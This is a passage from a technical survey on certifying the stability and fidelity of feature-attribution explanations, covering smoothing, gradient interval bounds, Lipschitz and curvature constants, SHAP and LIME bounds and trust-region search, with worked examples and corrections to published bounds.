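A certified overlap of 80% doesn't tell anyone which pixels make up the 80%. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They label the top K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant", repeat this on noisy copies of the image, and certify a pixel if it gets the same label with probability above a threshold τ (unrelated to the τ above). For all other pixels they abstain. Every certified pixel has the same radius,

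R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

Their usual settings are σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, which give R = 0.10. Within that distance, the certified label's probability can fall from 75% to 50% but no lower, so it remains the majority label. As with a smoothed classifier, a new run may still abstain. The certificates hold with 99.9% confidence.

Because the method needs only the output of an explanation, Anani and colleagues could compare 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, four of them convolutional networks and one a vision transformer. They used 100 photographs that two of the networks classified with high confidence, so the results describe easy images. They looked at three scores:

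- *Share certified:* the proportion of pixels that get either label rather than an abstention.
- *Localization:* in a two-by-two grid of photographs from different classes, the proportion of certified important pixels that fall in the photograph of the class in question. Chance is 25%.
- *Deletion:* how steeply the model's confidence drops when one blanks out the certified important pixels, starting with the most important.

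RISE and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) did best overall. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and gives more weight to the parts that were visible when the score was high. LRP passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the units that contributed. For maps computed at the input, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels, followed by LRP, while integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input had almost none. RISE and LRP also caused the steepest drops in confidence. With K at 10%, RISE, LRP and occlusion localized almost perfectly. LRP was not available for the transformer, where RISE had the best balance of certified share and localization.

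None of the scores is reliable on its own. Plain gradients computed at the input localized well, but hardly any of their pixels were certified. When Anani and colleagues computed the gradients at the last layer of a convolutional network and enlarged the result to the image's size, the maps had the largest certified share of all, but they were nearly constant grid patterns that localized no better than chance. Deleting the pixels these maps marked still caused a steep drop in confidence, probably because removing a grid of pixels from a photograph confuses a network wherever those pixels are. A large certified share can also consist mostly of pixels certified as unimportant, especially when K is small.

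At τ = 0.95, the certified share of every method fell to zero, which was unavoidable with 100 noisy copies. A pixel whose true probability is only 95% would still get the same label in all 100 copies 0.6% of the time, but the procedure allows an error of only 0.1%. Even unanimous agreement among 100 copies is therefore too little evidence, and for a single pixel, certification would take at least 135.

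The amount of computation also depends on the explanation method. RISE used 6,000 random masks per map, so certifying one image with 100 noisy copies takes 600,000 runs of the model. LRP needs about 100 forward and backward passes.

### Which model a smoothed explanation explains

Both certificates apply to an average over noisy copies of the input, not to the original model's explanation at the original input.

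In its simplest form, which keeps the signs of the gradients, SmoothGrad explains a smoothed version of the model. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the averaged score, so SmoothGrad is the smoothed model's ordinary gradient. Smoothing the two-feature model gives x₁ + 0.5 e^(−2σ²) sin(2x₂). With σ = 0.5, the correct gradient at (1, 0) is (1, 0.61) for the smoothed model and (1, 1) for the original.

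The steps that make certification possible break this link. Dropping the signs before averaging gives (1, 0.69). If we sparsify so that only the steepest feature in each noisy copy scores 1, the map is (1, 0) at every input, because feature 1 always has a slope of 1 and feature 2's slope is never larger. The map's certificate is perfect, since feature 1 ranks first at any radius. Yet at the input (1, 0), the original model is equally sensitive to both features.

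The average also includes slopes from the few noisy copies that the original model puts in the other class.

Deploying the smoothed model with its SmoothGrad map removes the mismatch if the model averages scores or probabilities. This approach does not work for the voting classifier of Cohen and colleagues, because each vote is constant except where it switches class. The gradient is therefore zero at almost every noisy copy of the input, and so the average gradient is also zero, even where the share of votes is changing quickly.

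Averaging can make a map less faithful to the original model without making it look worse. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, ran the grid test, without certification, on 5,000 ImageNet examples. Integrated gradients scored 40.2% without smoothing, 40.9% with uniform noise and 41.1% with normal noise. But localization is a loose check, because a map can highlight the right object and still be wrong about how the model uses it.

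### Enclosing every gradient a network can produce

Anyone who has to explain the original network can bound its gradient directly. The gradient of a ReLU network stays constant as long as none of its units switches on or off. Levine and colleagues report that Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used this in 2019 to compute an l2 radius within which the gradient map does not change.

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) allows units to switch on or off and bounds all the gradients that can result. The method starts from an l-infinity ball, a box in which each feature may move by up to ε. A forward pass with intervals in place of numbers gives a range for the input of every unit. If the range is entirely above zero, the slope of the unit is 1, and if it is entirely below, the slope is 0. Otherwise the slope may be anything from 0 to 1. A backward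 pass then combines these slopes with the weights, as in an ordinary gradient computation, to give an interval for each entry of the gradient.

The score 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has gradient (1, 3) at the input (1, 0). With ε = 0.4, both units stay on throughout the box, and the method returns exactly (1, 3). With ε = 0.6, either unit may switch off, and the intervals widen to [−1, 2] for the first entry and [0, 3] for the second. The only gradients that occur in this box are (1, 3), (−1, 1) and (2, 2). The second interval is wider than necessary because the method allows for both units being off together, which never happens in the box.

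The intervals are therefore sound but not tight. They require no sampling and take about as much computation as four forward passes, far less than any smoothing method.

The same calculation covers changes to the weights, which matters because earlier attacks had altered a model's weights to make its explanations misleading while the model stayed accurate, in some cases to hide bias. Wicker and colleagues let each weight w move by up to γ|w|. Slopes and weights then both range over intervals, so the backward pass must bound their products. If one factor lies within r of a and the other within t of b, the product lies within |a|t + r|b| + rt of ab. The certificate also covers harmless changes, such as storing the weights as 16-bit numbers, which typically alters each by less than 0.5%.

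Wicker and colleagues mostly used these intervals to certify a narrower property than stability. They chose a misleading explanation as a target, found the gradient in the enclosure closest to it, and checked that this gradient still differed from the target by more than a threshold. On two financial datasets, they tested whether a change could push gender into the five most important features. On four image datasets, the targets were 20 maps with a bright five-by-five square near a corner.

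Networks with ordinary training got no useful certificates, even on the chest X-rays, where such a network stood up well to actual attacks. Wicker and colleagues had to train networks for the purpose by adding the widths of the gradient intervals to the training loss. This pushes the network towards being linear near each training point, and the cost in accuracy varied widely:

| Data | Task | Cost in accuracy |
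|---|---|---|
| Adult, German Credit | Income, credit rating | None |
| MNIST | Digits | 2% for each 0.01 of ε in training |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays | 3% |
| DermaMNIST | Skin conditions | 5% |
| BloodMNIST | Blood cells | 20% |

For the medical images, the models were trained with ε and γ at 0.01 and certified at 0.025. On BloodMNIST, the share of images with a certificate against input changes rose from 0% to 73%. On MNIST, a proof for a fully connected network showed that no image, whatever its pixel values, would put the explanation in a corner. This is a strong result, but the property it establishes is weak, because an explanation can change in many ways without coming to resemble a square in the corner.

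They also tested stability in the usual sense on MNIST, by comparing the worst gradient in the enclosure with the original. They set the limit by eye, allowing the worst gradient to be up to twice as long as the original. This limit is too loose for most purposes, because a gradient of the same length pointing in the opposite direction would pass. Someone issuing a certificate could use the same intervals with a stricter limit.

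The special training also made bias easier to detect. When Wicker and colleagues deliberately biased the financial data by altering labels, the gradients of their specially trained networks put more weight on the sensitive feature than those of other networks did. Wicker and colleagues warn that this should supplement a proper fairness evaluation, not replace it.

Scale is the main limitation. The method handles fully connected and convolutional layers but not pooling or batch normalisation, which are both common in image classifiers. The experiments used images 28 pixels square and networks with up to just over half a million parameters. For a large network such as VGG16, the intervals become too wide to prove anything.

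### Angles and rankings

Two gradients can be close together and still produce maps that look quite different, because software usually rescales a map before displaying it, keeping only the relative sizes of its entries. Joo, Jeong and colleagues pointed out in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (2023) that dividing all the parameters in a network's last layer by ten changes neither the predicted class nor the rescaled map. But it divides the distance between any two gradients by ten, which makes a limit on that distance easier to meet without making the map more stable.

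The angle between two maps does not have this problem. Joo and colleagues showed that, for small steps, the angle depends on the curvature divided by the length of the gradient, so low curvature does not ensure a small angle where the gradient is short. They also warned against controlling only the angle during training, because the gradient could then shrink towards zero at the edge of the ball and reverse just beyond it.

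Wang and Kong set out to certify the angle. They average the explanation over a ball of radius r around the input. When the input moves, the ball moves with it, and only the parts of the two balls that do not overlap can make the averages differ. If no single explanation is longer than M, the average changes by a vector of length at most a = M V_U/V_S, where V_S is the volume of one ball and V_U is the volume that lies in exactly one of the two. Writing c for the length of the original average, they conclude that the cosine of the angle is at least

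c / √(c² + a²).

The last step of this argument is wrong. It assumes that the worst change is at right angles to the original average, but a change that also points slightly backwards turns the average further. Suppose the average is (1, 0) and a is 0.6. A change at right angles gives (1, 0.6), whose cosine with the original is 0.86. The change (−0.36, 0.48) also has length 0.6, but gives (0.64, 0.48), whose cosine is 0.80. The correct bound is √(1 − a²/c²) if a is less than c. Otherwise there is no bound, because the change could cancel the average or reverse it.

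The correction changes high similarities only slightly, for example from a published 0.9 to 0.87, but a certificate with a published value below 0.71 guarantees nothing. All the lower bounds that Wang and Kong report for fixed sizes of perturbation are in that range, from 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the geometry alone rules out a useful result at these settings. In 150,528 dimensions, two balls of radius 3.5 whose centres are 0.5 apart share almost no volume, so a is close to 2M, while c cannot exceed M. Wang and Kong checked 200,000 attacked digit images for each setting and found none that violated the published bound, but this does not prove that the bound holds.

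A certificate can also guarantee that the features keep their order of importance. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a radius within which no two features swap places. For each pair, the method divides the gap between the two importance scores by the fastest rate at which that gap can change. The smallest result is the certified radius. This is the margin certificate for classifiers applied to the gradient instead of the score, and the rate comes from the second derivatives. In the two-feature model at (1, 0.785), the importance scores are 1 and 0, so the gap is 1. The gap can change at a rate of at most 2, which gives a certified radius of 0.5, although the scores don't become equal until a distance of 0.785.

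Chen and colleagues found that the second derivatives in the denominator of this radius made training unstable, so they did not train networks to enlarge it. They used a measure they call ranking thickness instead, which is the average gap between a top feature and a lower one over a neighbourhood of the input. This average can be positive even if the two features swap places somewhere in the neighbourhood, so thickness is not a certificate. But it predicted resistance to attack well. On a dataset of criminal defendants, its correlation with the number of steps an attacker needed was 0.89, compared with 0.06 for a measure of curvature.

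Their training method widens the gaps and reduces curvature, but it requires two extra backward passes per step. On MNIST, it raised the share of the top 50 pixels that stayed in the top 50 under attack from 59.0% to 85.7%. This result is empirical, and they report no certified radii for these networks.

### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What stays fixed | Change covered | Certainty | Map it applies to | Scale |
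|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | At least i of the top K features | l2, tested at 0.03 | Stated probability | Smoothed | ImageNet |
| Anani and colleagues | Label of each certified pixel | l2, tested at 0.10 to 0.22 | 99.9% confidence | Smoothed | ImageNet |
| Wicker and colleagues | Interval for each gradient entry | l-infinity, tested at 0.025 on medical images; weights, by 2.5% | Certain | Original gradient of a specially trained network | Images 28 pixels square |
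| Wang and Kong | Angle between two maps | l2 | Certain after correction, apart from sampling error | Smoothed | ImageNet, but empty |
| Chen and colleagues | Order of the features | l2 | Certain, given a bound on second derivatives | Original gradient | No certified radii reported |

Gradient intervals are the most informative of these guarantees. If the interval for one feature lies entirely above the interval for another, their order cannot change. Wicker and colleagues also derive a bound on the angle from the same intervals, but a certified overlap or angle does not give intervals for the individual gradient entries. For a small network on tabular data, where the special training did not reduce accuracy, intervals are the natural choice. For a large image classifier, only the two methods that certify rankings or labels of a smoothed map have given usable results, and the pixel labels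 are easier to act on because they show where the guarantee applies.

Radii in the table that are numerically close can allow very different changes to an image. An l-infinity change of 0.025 can alter every colour value by 6 levels out of 255. An l2 change of 0.10, spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph with values from 0 to 1, alters each colour value by less than a tenth of a level. Rounding the colour values of a resized photograph to whole levels changes it by about 0.44 in l2, which is twice the largest radius that Anani and colleagues tested and about 15 times the one that Levine and colleagues used.

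## The Lipschitz assumptions behind both kinds of certificate

Most of the certificates described so far divide an allowed change by a bound on the rate of change. For a prediction, the allowed change is the margin, and the bound is the Lipschitz constant of the score, L. For a gradient explanation, the allowed change is the largest change in the gradient the user will accept, and the bound is the gradient-Lipschitz constant, K, which limits how fast the gradient can change and can't be derived from L. Attributions that remove features need only L, but that bound must hold on inputs with features removed as well as on inputs near the original.

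### Bounding the score and bounding its gradient

The two-feature model, s(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.5 sin(2x₂), has L = √2, which gives the prediction at (1, 0) a certified radius of 0.707. Inside that radius, the gradient can change from (1, 1) to (1, 0.16), since cos(2 × 0.707) is 0.16. Feature 2 can therefore lose most of its importance even though the predicted class stays the same.

Certifying the gradient requires K. The only second derivative that is not always zero is −2 sin(2x₂), whose size never exceeds 2, so K = 2. The gradient therefore changes by at most 0.2 within a distance of 0.2/2 = 0.1. The change actually stays within 0.2 up to a distance of 0.32, where cos(2x₂) falls to 0.8.

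K can be much larger without affecting the prediction's certificate. Changing the second term of the score to 0.005 sin(200x₂) leaves L, the certified radius, and both the margin and the gradient (1, 1) at the point (1, 0) unchanged. But K rises from 2 to 200, and the gradient becomes (1, −1) only 0.016 away. Conversely, L can be large when K is zero, as with a linear score whose slope is 100, which has L = 100.

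A ReLU network has a finite L but usually no finite K. For example, the gradient of the score 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is never longer than √10. It is (1, 3) at (1, 0.9999) and (2, 2) at (1, 1.0001). The gradient therefore changes by 1.41 over a distance of 0.0002, and it changes by just as much over any shorter step across the kink.

Smooth activation functions remove the jump. The usual replacement is softplus, log(1 + e^(βx))/β, which approaches ReLU as β grows. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) used β = 1,000 to imitate ReLU in their baseline network. At that setting the two functions never differ by more than 0.0007, but the second derivative of softplus reaches 250, so K exists but is too large to be of much use. A small β gives low curvature but makes the output at zero, log(2)/β, very large, and the problem worsens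 with more layers. Srinivas and colleagues therefore subtract log(2)/β from softplus, and the result approaches the line x/2 as β shrinks. They learn β for each layer during training and penalise large values.

A bound on curvature can also help to certify predictions, as with the method of Singla and Feizi. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derived a radius that needs no search. For two classes it is

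R = (−g + √(g² + 2KM)) / K,

where M is the margin and g is the length of the score's gradient at the input. At (1, 0) this gives only 0.52, less than the 0.707 from L, because the gradient there already has its greatest possible length. At (−0.3, 0.785) the score is 0.2, the gradient has length 1, and the formula gives 0.17, compared with 0.14 from L and a true distance of 0.2. The curvature formula does better when the score is flatter at the input than it is elsewhere and the boundary is close.

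### Attributions that remove features

SHAP, occlusion and RISE all compute attributions by combining the model's scores for versions of the input with some features removed. If those scores change slowly as the input changes, so do the attributions. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) worked out how the two rates of change are related in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*.

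Each SHAP credit is a weighted average of differences between two scores. When the input moves by δ, each score changes by at most L‖δ‖, so each difference changes by at most 2L‖δ‖. The weights add up to 1, so the credit also changes by at most 2L‖δ‖. Combining d such credits in the l_p norm gives

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ 2 d^(1/p) L ‖δ‖.

In the l2 norm, the factor is 2√d L, which is 2 × √2 × √2 = 4 for the two-feature model. With a baseline of (0, 0), the SHAP credits are x₁ and 0.5 sin(2x₂). Neither changes faster than its own feature, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

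The same L can certify both a prediction and a SHAP explanation, but the explanation's radius is much smaller. For a two-class score with margin M, the prediction's radius is M/L. At that distance, the bound allows the SHAP vector to move by up to 2√d M, more than enough to replace the explanation entirely. Limiting the movement to a tenth of the margin requires dividing the radius by 20√d. This factor is about 89 for a loan application with 20 features and about 7,760 for an ImageNet photograph.

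A better bound exists for models with few features. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) treats the attribution as a matrix acting on the list of scores for all 2^d sets of features. For Shapley values, this matrix stretches a vector by a factor of at most √(2/d). If removing a feature means switching it to a baseline, the resulting constant is L √(2^d/d), which is smaller than 2√d L for fewer than eight features. In the two-feature model, it is 2 instead of 4.

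Occlusion has the same bound as SHAP, 2√d L. RISE averages the score over random masks that leave a feature visible, with no subtraction, so its bound is √d L. But a smaller upper bound does not make a method more stable. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, RISE was consistently less stable than SHAP and CXPlain, a method that estimates the effect of removing single features. The two-feature model illustrates a possible reason. If each mask hides each feature with probability one half, the RISE attributions are x₁ + 0.25 sin(2x₂) and 0.5x₁ + 0.5 sin(2x₂). Each includes part of the other feature's effect, so a change in either feature moves both attributions. The true constant is 1.5, compared with 1 for SHAP.

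All these bounds also require L to hold on inputs with features removed, which may be far from the original. Take the score s = 1 + 10(1 − x₁)x₂ near the input (1, 0). The length of its gradient is ten times the distance from (1, 0), so within 0.05 of the input L is only 0.5, and the SHAP bound would be 1.41. Removing feature 1 by setting it to 0 changes the score to 1 + 10x₂, which has a slope of 10. Moving from (1, 0) to (1, 0.05) leaves the score at 1 but changes the SHAP values from (0, 0) to (−0.25, 0.25). This is a change of 7.07 per unit of distance, five times the bound. An L computed only on a small ball around the input, as many verifiers do, therefore cannot be used to certify SHAP.

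Khan and colleagues require L to hold only for at least a share 1 − α of pairs of data points within a distance r of each other, a condition they call probabilistic Lipschitzness. They conclude that the SHAP bound holds for at least a share 1 − β of such pairs, where β is at least α and allows for the inputs with features removed. The example above contradicts their lemma that β approaches α when such inputs are very rare in the data. If the data cluster tightly around (1, 0), nearly every pair satisfies L = 0.5, but no pair does after feature 1 is removed. When such inputs are rare, the data contain no evidence about the model's behaviour on them. Their theorem for occlusion has no such condition, but occlusion also runs the model on inputs with features removed, and in the example its attributions change by 10 per unit of distance.

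Even a small β would describe only the data as a whole, so it gives no guarantee for a particular loan applicant or against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random.

Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that L holds for all inputs. Their result also covers other ways of removing a feature. Replacing it with a fixed baseline, or with values drawn from the data regardless of the other features, keeps the score's constant at L. Drawing values that are plausible given the remaining features raises the constant to L + 2BM, where B is the largest absolute value of the model's output and M (not the margin) bounds how fast the distribution of plausible values shifts as the remaining features change. For two standardised, normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, their formula gives M = 1.54, so a model with L = 1 and outputs between −1 and 1 has a constant of 4.1.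 At a correlation of 0.99, the constant is about 11.

Plausible replacements have an advantage when the model changes instead of the input. Lin and colleagues proved that if the outputs of two models with d features never differ by more than ε, their Shapley values differ by at most 2√d ε. For example, if compressing a model with 20 features changes no output by more than 0.001, the Shapley values change by less than 0.009. With plausible replacements, the outputs only have to be this close on inputs that could occur in the data, rather than on all inputs as with the other two kinds of removal. Plausible replacements therefore make it harder to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature by altering its behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, an attack that has worked against LIME and SHAP.

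LIME in its usual form for tabular data does not satisfy the Lipschitz assumption for any value of L, because it first sorts each feature into bins. Khan and colleagues point out that two inputs on either side of a bin edge can be arbitrarily close and still get completely different explanations.

### Averaging over noise

Without the bins, LIME behaves much better. For the two-feature model with σ = 0.5, it gives feature 2 the same importance as SmoothGrad, 0.61. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that the two methods agree whenever the noise is normal and the number of copies is large. Both then set feature i's importance to the covariance between the score and that feature across the noisy copies, divided by σ².

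The average gradient has a finite gradient-Lipschitz constant even for a ReLU network, much as averaging votes gives a smoothed classifier a constant of 1/σ. Agarwal and colleagues give the constant for both methods as G/(2σ), where G is the maximum length of the gradient, but this is too small. For the score |x|, G is 1, and the averaged gradient changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at x = 0, which exceeds 0.5/σ. Their proof is off by a factor of 2 because it uses an integral in place of the total variation distance, which is half as large.

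The correct constant is √(2/π) G/σ, or about 0.80 G/σ. Two normal distributions whose centres are t apart have a total variation distance of at most 0.40 t/σ. If a vector's length is at most G, its averages under the two distributions differ by at most 2G times this total variation distance. The example of |x| shows that no smaller constant works in general. A certificate that uses the published constant overstates its radius by up to 60%.

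For the two-feature model with σ = 0.5, the corrected constant is 2.26, but the averaged gradient changes at a rate of at most 1.21. Averaging never increases K, so the original K = 2 is also valid, and it is the better choice because it is smaller.

| Explanation | Bound on change per unit of l2 distance | Where the constant must hold | Bound for the two-feature model | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
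| Gradient | K | In the ball | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP or occlusion | 2√d L | In the ball, with and without features removed | 4 | 1 |
| RISE | √d L | In the ball, with features removed | 2 | 1.5 |
| SmoothGrad or LIME without bins, σ = 0.5 | 0.80 G/σ | Everywhere | 2.26 | 1.21 |

The SmoothGrad bound applies to the exact average, so a certificate also has to allow for sampling error. Agarwal and colleagues give formulas for the number of copies needed, but these contain an unspecified constant, so they don't give a usable number. The number needed for LIME grows with the number of features, while the number for SmoothGrad hardly does. In their experiments on small datasets, SmoothGrad's explanations stabilized with 200 copies, and LIME needed more.

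### Checking the constant behind a certificate

Because an underestimated constant can make a certificate false, anyone judging one should find out how its issuer obtained the constant.

The simplest valid way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the layers. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and most activation functions have a constant of 1. Brau and colleagues call the result overly pessimistic, because it assumes that every layer stretches its input most in the direction that the next layer also stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together they leave the inputs unchanged, so L is 1, but the product of the layer constants is 100. The excess also compounds with depth. Fifty layers with a constant of 1.2 each give a product of about 9,100.

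Networks designed to have L = 1 avoid this by keeping every layer's constant at 1 or below. Some methods compute the weights through a formula that guarantees this limit, while others add a penalty during training. Brau and colleagues note that a penalty only brings the weights close to the limit, so the trained network needs a separate check.

The problem is more basic for transformers, the networks behind most language models, because a standard attention layer has no finite L over all inputs. The layer multiplies parts of the input by each other, so its output can change at an unlimited rate as the input grows. Some modified versions have a finite L, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

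Bounds on K build up layer by layer too. If h(x) = f(g(x)), Entesari and colleagues proved that in the l2 norm

K_h ≤ K_g L_f + K_f L_g².

The second term contains a square because g affects both how fast the input to f moves and how strongly that movement carries back to x. In the two-feature model, g doubles x₂, so L_g = 2 and K_g = 0, and f is half the sine of its input, so K_f = 0.5. The bound of 0.5 × 4 = 2 is exact. If every layer has L = 1, the formula adds up the layers' curvatures. The activation function tanh has a second derivative of at most 0.77, so ten tanh layers with L = 1 and linear maps that don't stretch their inputs give K ≤ 7.7. Designing a network for certified predictions therefore also makes its gradients easier to certify, as long as its activation functions are smooth.

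Both constants are smaller if they are computed by comparing each point only with the input in question. Entesari and colleagues call the result an "anchored" constant. Tanh has L = 1 overall, but its anchored constant at x = 2 is below 0.582. For the gradient of the two-feature model at (1, 0), the anchored constant is 1.45, which raises the certified radius from 0.10 to 0.14 when the gradient may change by at most 0.2.

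Another option is to bound the second derivatives only inside the ball. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) first finds the range of inputs each activation function can receive from points in the ball, then uses only the function's slope and curvature over that range. It splits larger regions into pieces and bounds each piece separately. In the two-feature model, the second derivative stays below 0.88 within 0.227 of (1, 0), and 0.88 × 0.227 is 0.2, so this certifies a radius of 0.227. Such a constant is valid only inside the ball it was computed for. ReLU networks can use the local bound on L but not the one on K.

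An estimate from sampled points is not a certificate. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured stability by searching for the neighbour that maximises the change in the explanation divided by the distance to the original input. They limited the search to 200 evaluations of the explanation method, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. This was fine for their purpose, because a large ratio proves that an explanation is unstable, but the largest ratio found is only a lower bound on the true maximum. For instance, near a kink in a ReLU network, every sampled neighbour could lie on the same side as the input, giving an estimate of 0.

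Using such an estimate outside the region searched is even worse. Within 0.1 of (1, 0), the gradient of the two-feature model changes by at most 0.199 per unit of distance. If we used this as K, we would certify that the gradient changes by at most 0.2 within a radius of 1.0, which is more than three times the true radius. Sampling is still useful for checking someone else's certificate, because one pair of points with a ratio above the claimed constant shows that the constant is too small.

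### Smoother models and robustly trained models

Several groups have tested whether smoother models have more stable explanations in practice. Khan and colleagues trained the same four-layer network with a strong limit on L, a weak limit, or no limit. For all three explanation methods they tested, the attributions changed least under the strong limit. Lin and colleagues used weight decay, which keeps weights small. They found that Shapley values changed less under perturbation as weight decay increased, for both wine-quality data and handwritten digits.

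These results agree with the theory, but scaling may explain part of the effect. As Joo and colleagues pointed out for gradients, shrinking the whole score makes explanations move less without making them more stable. Srinivas and colleagues deal with this by dividing the curvature at each input by the length of the gradient there. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and measured the slope and curvature of its loss on test images:

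| Training | Average gradient length | Average curvature | Average curvature relative to gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0% |
| Low-curvature design | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.3% |
| Low-curvature design with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3% |

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, reduced relative curvature by a factor of four as a side effect. The low-curvature design with a gradient penalty reduced it by a factor of more than ten. This design lost almost no accuracy and took less time to train than adversarial training. Relative to their length, its gradients were also about ten times as stable under random noise as those of the ordinary network.

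None of these averages is a valid K, because a certificate needs the maximum. Measuring curvature on the training data would be even more misleading, because Srinivas and colleagues report that gradients and curvature were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, although the ratio of curvature to gradient hardly differed.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, dispute the link between a classifier's resistance to attacks on its predictions and its resistance to attacks on its explanations. Their first results supported the link. As they gave adversarial training more weight, a small network's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 0 to 35%, and, by their measure, its explanations became harder to manipulate. They then added a term to adversarial training that penalised changes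 in the explanation under random noise, or, with the sign reversed, rewarded them. This barely changed accuracy under attack but changed the measure of explanation robustness several-fold.

That measure needs care. The attacker tries to make the explanation of one image look like the explanation of another, and the score is the distance that remains between the two afterwards. A larger distance counts as more robust. But it also depends on how far apart the explanations were to begin with, so the table adds the share of the original distance that the attack removed:

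| Network | Added term | Accuracy under attack | Distance before (× 10⁻⁷) | Distance after (× 10⁻⁷) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | None | 35.1% | 16.9 | 6.9 | 59% |
| Small convolutional | Penalises change | 35.3% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 64% |
| Small convolutional | Rewards change | 34.9% | 19.0 | 7.6 | 60% |
| ResNet-18 | None | 29.1% | 32.0 | 21.9 | 32% |
| ResNet-18 | Penalises change | 29.7% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
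| ResNet-18 | Rewards change | 29.3% | 70.2 | 36.3 | 48% |

Most of the differences disappear in relative terms. For ResNet-18, the network rated most robust by the published measure had the largest proportional drop in distance. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the starting distances. Their penalty probably made all the explanations fainter or more alike, which reduces the measured distance whether or not the explanations are stable.

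The same calculation also weakens the evidence for the link. In the small network, the attack removed 40% of the distance after ordinary training and 38% after the strongest version of the adversarial training they first used. In ResNet-18, it removed 56% after ordinary training but only 32% after adversarial training. Levine and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, where robust training hardly stabilised the gradient maps, is closer to the small network's result. Adversarial training seems to stabilise explanations in some networks and not in others, as one would expect if it limits the slope of the score directly and the curvature only as a side effect.

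## Certifying that an explanation matches the model throughout a region

A linear explanation is itself a small model, so anyone can run it on other inputs and compare its output with the original model's. A fidelity certificate guarantees that the two outputs stay close throughout a region. Fidelity certification tests how far from the original input the same explanation stays accurate, whereas a stability certificate covers explanations recomputed at each new input.

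Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, turned this into a search problem. Given a model s, an input x and an explanation e computed at x, find the largest half-width w such that

|s(z) − e(z)| ≤ t

for every input z whose features all lie within w of those of x. The user chooses the tolerance t. The resulting cube, an l-infinity ball, is called a trust region. Dhurandhar and colleagues measure fidelity as 1 − |s(z) − e(z)|, so a required fidelity of 0.75 is a tolerance of 0.25.

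For the two-feature model, s(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.5 sin(2x₂), the gradient at (1, 0) is (1, 1), which gives the explanation e(z) = z₁ + z₂. Its error, |z₂ − 0.5 sin(2z₂)|, reaches 0.1 when z₂ is 0.54 from zero, so at a tolerance of 0.1 the trust region has a half-width of 0.54. Within it, a reader can estimate scores by hand. At (0.5, 0.3) the explanation gives 0.8, so the model's score must be between 0.7 and 0.9 (it is 0.78). A robustness certificate would guarantee only that the score is positive.

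### Robustness as the case of a constant explanation

Dhurandhar and colleagues remark that certifying a classifier's robustness is a special case of their problem, in which the explanation is a constant function. Suppose the explanation is "positive class" for every input, and it matches the model wherever the model predicts the positive class. The largest cube in which it always matches is then the largest cube in which the prediction cannot change. For the two-feature model at (1, 0), this cube has a half-width of 0.55.

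The general problem is therefore at least as hard as verifying a classifier. Someone who has the network's weights can still use a verifier to check a given cube, because subtracting a linear explanation from a ReLU network leaves another ReLU network. Dhurandhar and colleagues assume only that they can query the model, as with a commercial model behind an interface. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can exclude a narrow spike between the points queried, so they settle for a cube that is correct with high probability.

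A constant explanation can have a large trust region and still be uninformative. If a model's output stays between 0.9 and 1 throughout a cube, the constant 0.95 matches it to within 0.05 but gives no information about the features.

### How Ecertify searches for the cube

The Ecertify algorithm starts from the largest cube that has passed so far (at first, usually just the input itself) and tries a larger one. It spends up to Q queries looking for a violation in the region between the two cubes. If it finds none, the larger cube passes, and the next candidate is twice as wide or, once the search has an upper limit, halfway to that limit. If it finds a violation, it lowers the upper limit and tries the midpoint between the limit and the last cube that passed. The experiments allowed ten rounds.

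There are three strategies for choosing the queries:

- *Uniform:* draw all Q points evenly from the region.
- *Incremental:* split the budget into about log₂ Q batches. Each batch places random centres in the region and draws points from a normal distribution around each. The number of centres doubles from batch to batch, so the search moves from a few dense clusters to many thin ones.
- *Adaptive:* place random centres in the same way, but after a few queries around each, keep only the half with the worst matches. Repeat with more queries per centre until one centre is left.

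For uniform sampling, the guarantee is simple. Suppose the worst fidelity in the region falls short of the requirement by at least ε. Then the probability of finding a violation is at least

1 − exp(−Q·F),

where F is the share of the region in which fidelity is within ε of its worst value. The clustered strategies have similar bounds, with F measured around the best centre, so they gain most when a centre happens to land near a violation.

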